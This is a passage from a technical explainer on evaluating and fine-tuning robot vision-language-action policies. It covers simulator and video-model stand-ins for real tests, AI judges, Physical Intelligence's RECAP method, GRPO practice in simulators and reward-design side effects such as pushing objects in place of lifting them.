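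The team measured agreement in two ways. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated success rate and $N$ the number of policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

where the bars mean averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. A simulator that reported exactly half of every real success rate would still get $r=1$, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right.

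The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks the order:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, the MMRV finds the wrongly ordered pair with the largest real difference in success rate, then averages those differences across policies. Suppose policies A, B and C really succeed 20, 50 and 55 per cent of the time. If the simulator only swaps B and C, the MMRV is 0.033. If it ranks A above both, the MMRV is 0.33, because A's real success rate is much lower than theirs.

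Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER with the policies' prediction error on held-out demonstrations. The averages over three tasks for Google's robot were:

| Predictor of real success | Correlation (higher is better) | MMRV (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomised appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.92 | 0.056 |

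SIMPLER was clearly the better predictor. But three of the six policies compared were the same RT-1 network at the start of training, 15 per cent of the way through and at the end, and such large differences are easy to detect.

Simulation results were much less predictive of real-robot results on RoboDojo, which tests models in both settings. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* found rank correlations between the two settings of 0.18 to 0.58 across nine models, depending on the measure. InternVLA-A1 had the second-highest success rate on real robots but tied for seventh in simulation. The Pearson correlation between the published simulated and real-robot success rates is about 0.71, but it falls to 0.19 without π0.5, which was far ahead of the other models on real robots.

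Most of the tasks in the two parts differ, which may explain some of the disagreement. On the six tasks they share, the models generally made less progress on real robots, especially when hanging mugs or inserting tubes. These tasks require precise contact, which is hard to simulate.

### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that Lian and colleagues used to test policies without instructions, became the standard test for VLAs, and many models came to score above 95 per cent. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, with the objects moved by amounts too small to notice.

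When the team moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90 per cent to zero. π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on LIBERO Goal, one of the four parts. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper still went to where the bottle had been and closed.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the test at a time. The success rates for four of their ten models, in per cent, were:

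| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT is the later version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, and π0-FAST is the version of π0 with compressed action tokens. A wrist camera helped, and without one OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 16.8 per cent of the time after the main camera moved.

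Changes in wording lowered success by an average of 25 points across all ten models, although Fei and colleagues describe the models as largely insensitive to such changes. They have better evidence that models ignore instructions. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup.

They also found that a blank instruction caused a significant drop only on LIBERO Long. This is surprising, because the policies that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions mostly failed on LIBERO Goal.

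These results suggest that the policies had partly memorised where to move. They did use the cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when the team blacked out every image. Several models coped well with extra objects on the table, but the policies seem to have used the images more to recognise a familiar scene than to find the object in it. They were trained on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations, so the results are weaker evidence of how the same models would behave after more varied training.

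Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 87.8 per cent for its model and 85.7 per cent for π0.5 across all the changes. The new model succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time when the arm started in a new pose, the change that had reduced π0's success rate to 6.6 per cent. The paper reports that the model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

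The altered benchmarks expose weaknesses that LIBERO doesn't. But they run entirely in simulation, so a score of 87.8 per cent doesn't predict the success rate on any real robot.

### Testing a policy inside a video model

A physics simulator needs a three-dimensional model of each object, with a suitable weight and friction. For SIMPLER, building a working cabinet took the most human effort. A video model instead learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot moves. A typical test works as follows:

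1. The video model receives a real picture of the starting scene.
2. The policy looks at the picture and chooses an action chunk.
3. The video model predicts the camera images that would follow.
4. The policy chooses its next actions from those images, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.
5. A person or an AI judge decides whether the generated video shows a success.

Google DeepMind tested its own policies this way in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a version of its Veo video model trained further on robot data. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and ran over 1,600 real trials to check the predictions. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

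The team also used an image editor to change the starting pictures, then built the same scenes on a real table. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though across only a few conditions.

Researchers can also use a video model to test situations that would be dangerous to set up with a real robot. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another test, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures with real props. Finding a hazard this way is useful even if the predicted success rates are wrong. However, a test that finds no hazards is only weak evidence that the robot is safe.

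The Veo model sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and it had trouble with contact, especially with small objects. Each test lasted only eight seconds, too short for household tasks that take minutes.

Other video models overestimate success because they show failed grasps as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions with a physics simulator and found that baseline video models predicted success rates of roughly $0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the correct rate. A policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time. The project's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Since DeepMind's predictions were too low and the baseline models' were too high, no single correction works for every video model.

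Some academic papers report very high correlations between predicted and real success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's joint positions as well as its camera images and feeds both back to the policy. Across three policies and four tasks, the correlation was 0.95.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies from RoboArena, each tested in 90 sessions. But its video model receives the starting image and the actions the policy took in each session, so someone has to run the real robot first. Those actions also already include the policy's reactions to what happened. The comparison is a good check of the video model, but it doesn't replace the real test.

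Video models can also get an easy comparison wrong. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), RT-1 had a higher success rate in one of three video models after 15 per cent of its training than at the end, although the fully trained policy did better on the real robot. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a video model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the model.

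### AI judges

PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, the tool described in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, scores recordings with a process reward model. Such a model is trained to estimate from video how much of a task the robot has completed. Engineers also use these models to train robots, but this tool uses one only to measure results.

For each recording, the tool produces a curve of the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose progress rises to 0.6, falls to 0.2 when the robot drops an object, and climbs back to 0.5. The maximum progress is 0.6, and the robot has recovered 0.3 of the 0.4 it lost, or 75 per cent.

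Annotators marked 2,244 stretches of video from 700 recordings as either progress or regress, so that such judges could be compared with people. The best judge, Robo-Dopamine, matched their labels 84 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that about 81 per cent of the stretches showed progress, so a judge that always answered "progress" would score almost as well. Robo-Dopamine detected only half of the stretches that showed regress. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the annotators' labels 63 per cent of the time.

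Some mistakes come from comparing only two images, which may not show that the robot has undone an earlier step. In cases where the history mattered, Robo-Dopamine was right 75 per cent of the time, while RoboMeter, which uses a longer sequence, was right 94 per cent of the time. RoboMeter scores about two hours of video in 46 seconds on one graphics card.

The team then used Robo-Dopamine to estimate success rates on RoboDojo, counting an episode as a success if its progress ever reached 1. For the nine models tested on real robots, the estimates differed from the official rates by 1.3 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation was 0.96. But eight of the nine official rates were below 5 per cent, so a judge that called every episode a failure would have been off by only 3.8 points on average. The rule could also count an episode as a success when the robot finishes the task and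 then spoils it, like the one that poured out the ice and tipped over the cup.

AI judges can add their own errors when they score generated video. WorldGym, an academic video-model test, originally used GPT-4o as its judge. According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), WorldGym's protocol takes the majority of five judgements for each episode. If each judgement had an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But voting doesn't help much if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows GPT-4o giving scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 to videos in which the scene hardly changed.

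### When can a team use a substitute?

Simulators and video models can rank policies whose performance clearly differs, if a team has already checked these tools against the same real robot on similar tasks. They are therefore useful for discarding weak versions during development. Li and colleagues intended SIMPLER for this kind of guidance, not as a replacement for real tests. The evidence from RoboDojo is discouraging for ranking policies that perform similarly.

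Using an AI judge to score recordings of real robots is the most promising way to estimate a success rate, because the robot's behaviour is real and only the scoring can be wrong. People still need to check a sample of the scores, particularly for policies that succeed often, since the RoboDojo result provides little evidence about those policies.

A team can correct a video model's success rate with some real trials, but this may not greatly reduce the number of real trials needed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 per cent of 1,000 generated episodes. The team then tests it from 50 other starting scenes, both in the video model and on the real robot. In eight of these scenes only the generated episode succeeds, and in two only the real one does. The video model therefore overestimates the success rate by $(8-2)/50=12$ percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 48 per cent.

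The margin of error is about ±12 points, compared with ±14 for the 50 real trials alone. Adding the 1,000 generated episodes improved precision only as much as about 13 extra real trials would have. If the real and generated results had differed in just two scenes, one in each direction, the combined test would have been as precise as about 230 real trials. A high correlation between real and generated success rates doesn't show how much the generated episodes help, because it doesn't compare individual episodes.

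A team can't rely on any of these substitutes to rank policies or estimate their success rates on a new task until it has some real results to compare them with. A substitute that closely matched real results on earlier tasks may not do so on the new one, since Nguyen and colleagues reported that even real-robot rankings changed from one robot to another.

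## Why did rewards return, and how does π*0.6 learn from experience?

Testing a policy produces hundreds of recorded episodes, each labelled as a success or failure, but behaviour cloning can't make good use of them. Copying every episode would include the failures, while copying only the successes would lose the good parts of the failed attempts and keep the clumsy parts of the successful ones.

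Amin and colleagues argued for bringing rewards back when Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6 in November 2025. They wrote that getting a robot to succeed half the time by imitation isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time and at a person's speed is very hard. Because small errors compound, the policy needs to learn from its own rollouts. Many of the actions in those rollouts are wrong, so the team needs a way to identify the ones worth copying.

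Operators' corrections, as in HG-DAgger, can fix large mistakes but do little to make a policy faster. Once the company's shirt-folding policy was nearly as fast as its operators, the operators found it hard to correct at all.

A success label is easier to provide, but it covers the whole episode. One of the company's robots struggled to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it had earlier picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle. Working out which actions caused a result is called credit assignment, and it is the main purpose of the reward and value function in the company's method.

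### How RECAP works

The method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The team begins with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task, then goes through these steps one or more times:

1. The policy attempts the task many times. People label each episode a success or a failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
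2. The team trains a value function on all the data collected so far. From the camera images and the instruction, it predicts how well the rest of the episode will go.
3. The team uses the value function to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold, and trains the policy on all the data with these marks as an extra input.

Amin and colleagues restart each round of training from the general pretrained model instead of the previous round's policy, which they found useful for preventing drift.

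The reward is the same for every task:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a successful episode}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failed episode}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

A successful episode's return is minus the number of steps it took, and a failed episode's return is much lower because $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The team then divides the values for each task by its maximum episode length, so that they lie between −1 and 0. If the maximum is 1,000 steps, a state from which the robot is certain to succeed in 400 more steps has a value of −0.40.

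The value function is a smaller vision-language model that gives a probability to each of 201 possible values, spaced 0.005 apart. Its prediction is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. For each moment in an episode, its training target is what happened in the rest of that episode.

The advantage compares what happened over the next 50 steps, or one second, with what the value function predicted:

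$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

On the 1,000-step scale, each step has a reward of −0.001, so the rewards over one second, or 50 steps, total −0.05. If the value rises from −0.40 to −0.30 during that second, the advantage is −0.05 + 0.10 = +0.05, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot hesitates and the value stays at −0.40, the advantage is −0.05. But waiting for a coffee grinder to finish is part of the task, so the value should rise by 0.05 each second, which gives an advantage of zero.

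The same formula can trace the portafilter problem back to the grasp. Suppose that just before the grasp, the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding, that success takes 300 more steps, and that a failure has a value of −1. The value is then 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.37. If a bad grip lowers the chance of success to 50%, with success still taking 300 more steps, the value falls to −0.65. The bad grasp then has an advantage of −0.05 − 0.28 = −0.33, before the robot has even tried to insert the portafilter. This works only if the bad angle is visible to the cameras. If it isn't, the value will not fall until the insertion goes wrong, and the wrong actions will get the negative advantage.

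### Asking the policy for better actions

The team converts each advantage to text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the policy receives along with the instruction. For each task, the team sets the threshold between the two, which is usually not zero, so that about 40 per cent of the rollout data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, only about 10 per cent does.

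The policy is still trained to imitate recorded actions, with the same kind of loss as before. It learns which actions go with the text "positive" and which go with "negative". When the robot works on its own, the text is always set to "positive".

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the policy's behaviour:

$$\pi(a\mid\text{positive},o,\ell)=\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\;\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a,o,\ell)}{P(\text{positive}\mid o,\ell)}$$

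Suppose the robot grips the portafilter straight in 30 per cent of the data and at a tilt in the other 70 per cent. The label is positive for 80 per cent of the straight grasps and 20 per cent of the tilted ones, so 38 per cent of all grasps are labelled positive. A policy that has learned these proportions perfectly will grip straight 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.38 = 63 per cent of the time when its text input includes "positive".

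Raising the fraction in the formula to a power $\beta$ and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 can strengthen the effect. With $\beta=2$, the robot would grip straight 87 per cent of the time. To make this possible, the team leaves out the text in 30 per cent of training examples, so the policy also learns action probabilities without it. High values of $\beta$ can make the robot move too aggressively, so the team mostly uses $\beta=1$ and goes no higher than about 2.5.

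With $\beta=1$, this resembles a quantilizer. The numerator can't exceed 1, so if 40 per cent of actions in a situation are positive, no action can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was in the data. This limit applies to a single decision by a perfectly trained policy, and it multiplies over the decisions in an episode.

Under this formula, the policy also cannot learn an action that is missing from the data. New behaviour must come from randomness in the policy or from operators' corrections, and Amin and colleagues list this weak exploration as a limitation. RECAP therefore depends on an imitation-trained policy that already does roughly the right thing. A robot starting from random movements, like the one in DeepMind's brick-stacking experiment, would have few good actions to label.

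The company also used these labels before the model practised any particular task. It trained a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and marked about 30 per cent of the data as positive. Pretraining therefore taught π\*0.6 to distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones.

### Physical Intelligence's own tests

The company tested RECAP on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, using a pair of robot arms. The tasks and the new data were:

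| Task | Time limit | Episodes collected |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds |
| Fold diverse laundry | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds |

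The diverse laundry included 11 kinds of item, but the reported results are for button-up shirts, one of the hardest.

The main measure was throughput, which combines speed and reliability by counting successes per hour. On diverse laundry and espresso, the new data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the policy fine-tuned on demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry.

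The company also claims in its web announcement that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. This doesn't fit the paper's figures. If the failure rate halved and the success rate ended above 90 per cent, it must have started at around 80 per cent or higher. The claim may refer to an earlier version of the model.

Folding T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence that the rewards helped, because the robots received no corrections on that task. The success rate was already high, but throughput rose by about 50 per cent over two rounds. Box assembly needed more data. Its throughput fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second. Most of the remaining failures were episodes that ran out of time.

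The company also reports that the robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the robots can keep working for long periods, but not how often they fail.

In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The team laid out the shirt in a way that often led the starting policy to fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 episodes each, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper says the policy learned this without any corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewards alone.

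The team also compared RECAP with two older ways of using advantages. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high advantages. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly raises the probability of high-advantage actions but limits how much each update can change the policy. On the T-shirts and shorts task, RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR produced a fairly reliable but slow policy, and PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update.

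All three methods used the same robot data, which strengthens the comparison. But PPO normally collects new data after every few updates, and here it had to learn from a fixed set. AWR and PPO also started from π0.6, which lacked the advantage-labelled pretraining. The result supports RECAP for learning from stored robot data, but it doesn't show that PPO would do worse where new attempts are easy to collect, as in a simulator.

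### What does the reward ask for?

The reward formula contains nothing specific to shirts or coffee, so a team can use it for a new task without measuring the height of a brick or finding a sensor for a folded sleeve. The success label now describes the task. The company's raters judge each episode on several aspects of quality, and the team combines their judgements into a label of success or failure. In the collar test, the team changed the robot's behaviour by changing what counted as success, without changing the formula.

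In the original RECAP method, people label the episodes, and the failures stay in the training data because the value function needs them to learn which situations lead to failure. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, incorrectly states that a vision-language model labels the episodes and that RECAP discards the failures. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) changes the original method by training its policy only on successful episodes, but it still uses the failures to train the value function.

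The specification also includes the rule that every correction counts as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If an operator takes over late and drags the cup across the table to save the attempt, the policy learns to treat dragging as a good action.

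The formula also rewards speed in every task. This suits a factory that wants more boxes per hour, but it can conflict with care. For example, if an operator slows down just above the saucer before setting down a cup, 25 extra steps lower the value by 0.025 on the 1,000-step scale. A hard landing does not lower the value unless it leads a rater to mark the episode as a failure.

The reward even sets a price for risk. Suppose a careful robot is certain to succeed in 400 steps, while a hasty one needs 375 steps but sometimes fails, and a failure again has a value of −1. The two have equal value if the hasty robot fails with probability $p$, where

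$$-0.375(1-p)-p=-0.40$$

This gives $p=0.04$. Saving half a second therefore increases the expected reward as long as it causes fewer than four extra failures in 100 attempts. The reward penalises a badly folded shirt and a broken cup equally. RECAP doesn't fully maximise the reward, because it only shifts the policy towards the better actions in its data, but that shift is still towards higher reward.

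A supermarket robot project shows how such a reward can remove useful behaviour. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP for a humanoid that moves bags of crisps from a box to a shelf. Operators had recorded long demonstrations in which the robot turned back after each bag to fetch the next, and the policy trained on them restocked up to four bags in a row.

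After RECAP, the robot shelved only one bag before someone had to reset it. The value function was highest when a bag was on the shelf, so turning back counted as lost progress and received a low advantage. The demonstrations had included getting ready for the next bag, although nobody had listed it as a requirement. The reward did not include this step, and the robot stopped doing it. Sala Sisó and colleagues suggest changing the reward or marking the return movement as positive.

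### Results from other teams

*RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction of RECAP because the official code and trained models were not available when the paper was submitted. Other groups have also tested their own adaptations, and several started from models without the company's advantage-labelled pretraining.

The supermarket robot succeeded in 32 per cent of 50 attempts before RECAP, 42 per cent after one round and 22 per cent after two. With so few attempts, neither result is clearly different from the starting rate, although the drop from 42 to 22 per cent is probably real. Successful attempts became slightly faster after each round, from 24.3 seconds to 22.4 and then 21.1.

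Sala Sisó and colleagues think the second round did worse because the robot's own attempts had begun to outweigh the demonstrations, which covered a wider range of situations. A humanoid also sways and shifts its feet, so the same situation rarely looks the same twice. This makes values harder to estimate than for arms fixed to a table. The project had 81 demonstrations and 116 rollouts, far less data than Physical Intelligence used.

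*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides a larger test, with 120 trials for each policy on each task. The team fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations and corrections, then applied one round of an adapted RECAP. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Before RECAP | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in a vase | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 85.8 | 91.7 |
| Plug in a charger and put away the phone | 60.0 | 82.5 |
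| Assemble a stool | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| Pack a phone box | 79.2 | 75.0 |

The average rose from 81.0 to 85.8 per cent, but only the gain on the charger task is unlikely to be due to chance. The starting policies had already learned from corrections, which left less room for improvement on some tasks. The team also used RECAP as a comparison for the method it was developing, so it had less reason to optimise RECAP.

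*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) found no clear benefit from advantage conditioning in robotic chess. The study combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded 32 per cent of the time. Three versions of advantage conditioning did about as well as behaviour cloning. When corrections were added, the best version beat cloning on one evaluation schedule and lost to it on another.

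Results from a related method are more encouraging, though the tests are small. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) used Evo-RL, a framework that also alternates between collecting rollouts and retraining. After two rounds of 20 rollouts each, plus human corrections, success at folding clothes rose from 75 to 90 per cent, or from 15 to 18 of 20 test attempts.

These studies suggest that a team can't expect the improvement Physical Intelligence reported just by adding advantage labels to an existing model. They don't refute the company's results, because none of them repeated the full method with its pretraining. They also mostly measured success rates, while the company's largest gains were in throughput.

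One likely reason is that a value function trained on little data makes poor predictions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan studied this in *SimPT*, using π0.5 on seven simulated tasks with 1,400 trials per method. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave a success rate of 67.3 per cent, RECAP raised it to 76.5 per cent, and HG-DAgger, which only imitated the corrections, reached 82.1 per cent. The corrections came from a program that could read the simulator's exact state, so they were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

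Wang and colleagues found that the value function had overfitted. It made predictions on the same episodes it was trained on, and in one example the value rose before the gripper had closed on the object. The predictions also fluctuated from frame to frame, which can produce wrong labels when the program subtracts one value from another.

The team split the episodes into five groups and predicted the values in each group with a model trained on the other four. It then smoothed the predictions over time. With these two changes and the same training data, success on a real robot that plugged in network cables rose from 18 of 25 attempts to 24 of 25. In simulation, success rose less, from 76.5 to 79.4 per cent, and remained below the result from imitating corrections.

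## What other ways are there to fine-tune these models with rewards?

RECAP collects hundreds of episodes on real robots, then retrains the whole policy on the recordings. Other methods run the policy in a simulator, where many attempts are easy to run, or in a video model. Some methods also use real robots but use the reward to train only small networks added to the VLA, which can require as little as 15 minutes of robot data.

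### Practice in a simulator

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a VLA in a simulator. They started with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens, because the training formula needs the probability of each action. After some training on demonstrations, the policy tries each simulated scene eight times, choosing at random among its likely actions. The reward is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

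The method has no value function. It compares each rollout with the others from the same scene, an approach called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) that came from language models. If $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a robot tries four times to put a cup on a saucer and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If it succeeds three times out of four, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has −1.73. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the rewards are all the same, so the team discards the group and collects more.

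Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy grasp in a successful attempt counts as a good action. These errors should average out over many rollouts, because helpful actions appear more often in successful ones. A simulator can supply enough rollouts, but they are hard to collect on a real robot, which is one reason RECAP uses a value function to judge each action separately.

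Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

where $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the robot tried it. The clip function replaces values outside the range 0.8 to 1.28 with the nearest limit. Once a good action has become 28 per cent more likely, there is nothing to gain from raising its probability further in that update.

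A single update can usually multiply an action's probability by at most 1.2, but Li, Zuo and colleagues raised this limit so that unlikely actions could gain probability faster. They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because the limit doesn't restrict the total change over many updates, an action with a probability of 0.1 per cent could pass 10 per cent after 19 updates at the raised limit. Nothing in the formula keeps the final policy close to the demonstrators, so the earlier bounds on how much harm an imitator can do no longer help.

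On LIBERO, success rose from 91.0 to 99.1 per cent. On 12 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it rose from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent. With only one demonstration per LIBERO task, practice raised success from 48.9 to 96.9 per cent, which is higher than imitation alone achieved with 50 demonstrations per task.

But practice needs some successes to start from. On five RoboTwin tasks, a model with no demonstrations of the task stayed at 0 per cent. Practice raised the average success rate from 7.3 to 25.4 per cent with 100 demonstrations, and from 28.2 to 50.4 per cent with 1,000. On one of these tasks, picking up two bottles, the policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded 1.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about 9 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the policy learns nothing from the rest.

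Other simulator methods use similar loops with different algorithms. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several, including VLA-RL, which uses PPO, and RIPT-VLA, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group.

### Is "pushcut" an improvement or a loophole?

In one of the simulated tasks, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table. It also learned to push in tasks that required placing one object beside another. Li, Zuo and colleagues call this "pushcut" and present it as a more efficient solution that the policy discovered.

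The reward had no bonus for speed, so pushing probably spread because it succeeded more often than grasping. The formula divides by the length of the rollout, which gives each action in a short success more weight and may also have helped pushing spread.

DeepMind's arm learned to flip the brick in much the same way, since its reward also depended on where an object ended up and not on how it got there. But the upside-down brick was useless, while here the can ended up next to the pot, as instructed.

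Whether pushing the can is better than lifting it depends on what else people care about. Pushing is probably fine for a sealed can on a clear, smooth table. But an open can of soup might spill, and a heavy one might scratch the table or knock over a glass. If the success check measures only where the can ends up, all of these attempts earn a reward of 1. The demonstrations avoided these problems because the arm lifted the can over the table. After fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the robot will keep avoiding them only if they lower the reward.

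The new method also has to work outside the simulator. Whether a can slides or tips over depends on friction and on where the gripper touches it, and simulators only approximate both. The team's real-robot tests did not include the pushing tasks, so they don't show whether the pushes would work on a real table.

A team can look for such cases by watching successful rollouts that differ from the demonstrations. If people would reject the robot's method when the can is full or the table is crowded, the team needs to add those scenes to the robot's practice and count spills as failures in the success check.

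### What does practice add to generalisation?

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared reinforcement learning with further imitation on one simulated task, putting an object on a plate. Both versions started from OpenVLA. The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, after which more demonstrations stopped helping. The other version practised with PPO and earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The success rates, in per cent, were:

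| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unseen table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Object and plate in new positions | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

Under training conditions, reinforcement learning scored almost 16 points higher than imitation, although the paper describes the two as comparable. Part of reinforcement learning's lead in the other tests therefore comes from this higher starting level. On an unseen table, imitation lost 8 per cent of its success rate and reinforcement learning lost 10 per cent, so the reinforcement training did not make the policy less sensitive to the table's appearance.

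Starting from a new pose reduced the success rate of imitation by 57 per cent and that of reinforcement learning by only 15 per cent, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest. During practice, the reinforcement learning policy reached awkward positions and learned to recover from failed grasps, while the motion planner's demonstrations covered only a narrow set of paths. Human demonstrations with deliberate recoveries, like those in RaC, might have narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues note that their study covers only one type of task, uses no human demonstrations and takes place entirely in simulation.

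They also found that PPO consistently did better than GRPO. PPO could collect new attempts here, whereas in Physical Intelligence's comparison with RECAP it relied on stored recordings.

Practice doesn't improve everything, however. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (September 2026) reports that practice with PPO on LIBERO's usual scenes and instructions changed π0.5's success rates by no more than four points on altered versions of the benchmark labelled "Swap" and "Task". Liu and colleagues varied the objects, tables and positions during practice, whereas LIBERO's scenes barely change. If a policy can earn the reward by repeating a memorised movement, the reward doesn't train it to rely more on the instruction.

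### Practice inside a video model

Someone has to build each scene in a physics simulator. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulator with a small video model trained on LIBERO recordings.

The reward measures how closely the predicted images match a demonstration. In the version that worked best, the video model makes one prediction from the policy's actions and another from the demonstrator's actions, and the reward is

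$$R=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda_1\,|\hat o_t-\hat o_t^{\text{demo}}|+\lambda_2\,d(\hat o_t,\hat o_t^{\text{demo}})\Big]$$

Here $\hat o_t$ and $\hat o_t^{\text{demo}}$ are the two predicted images at step $t$. The first term compares them pixel by pixel, and $d$ uses a neural network to measure how different they look. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms. Comparing two predictions is fairer than comparing a prediction with a real image, because any blur the video model adds is likely to be in both.

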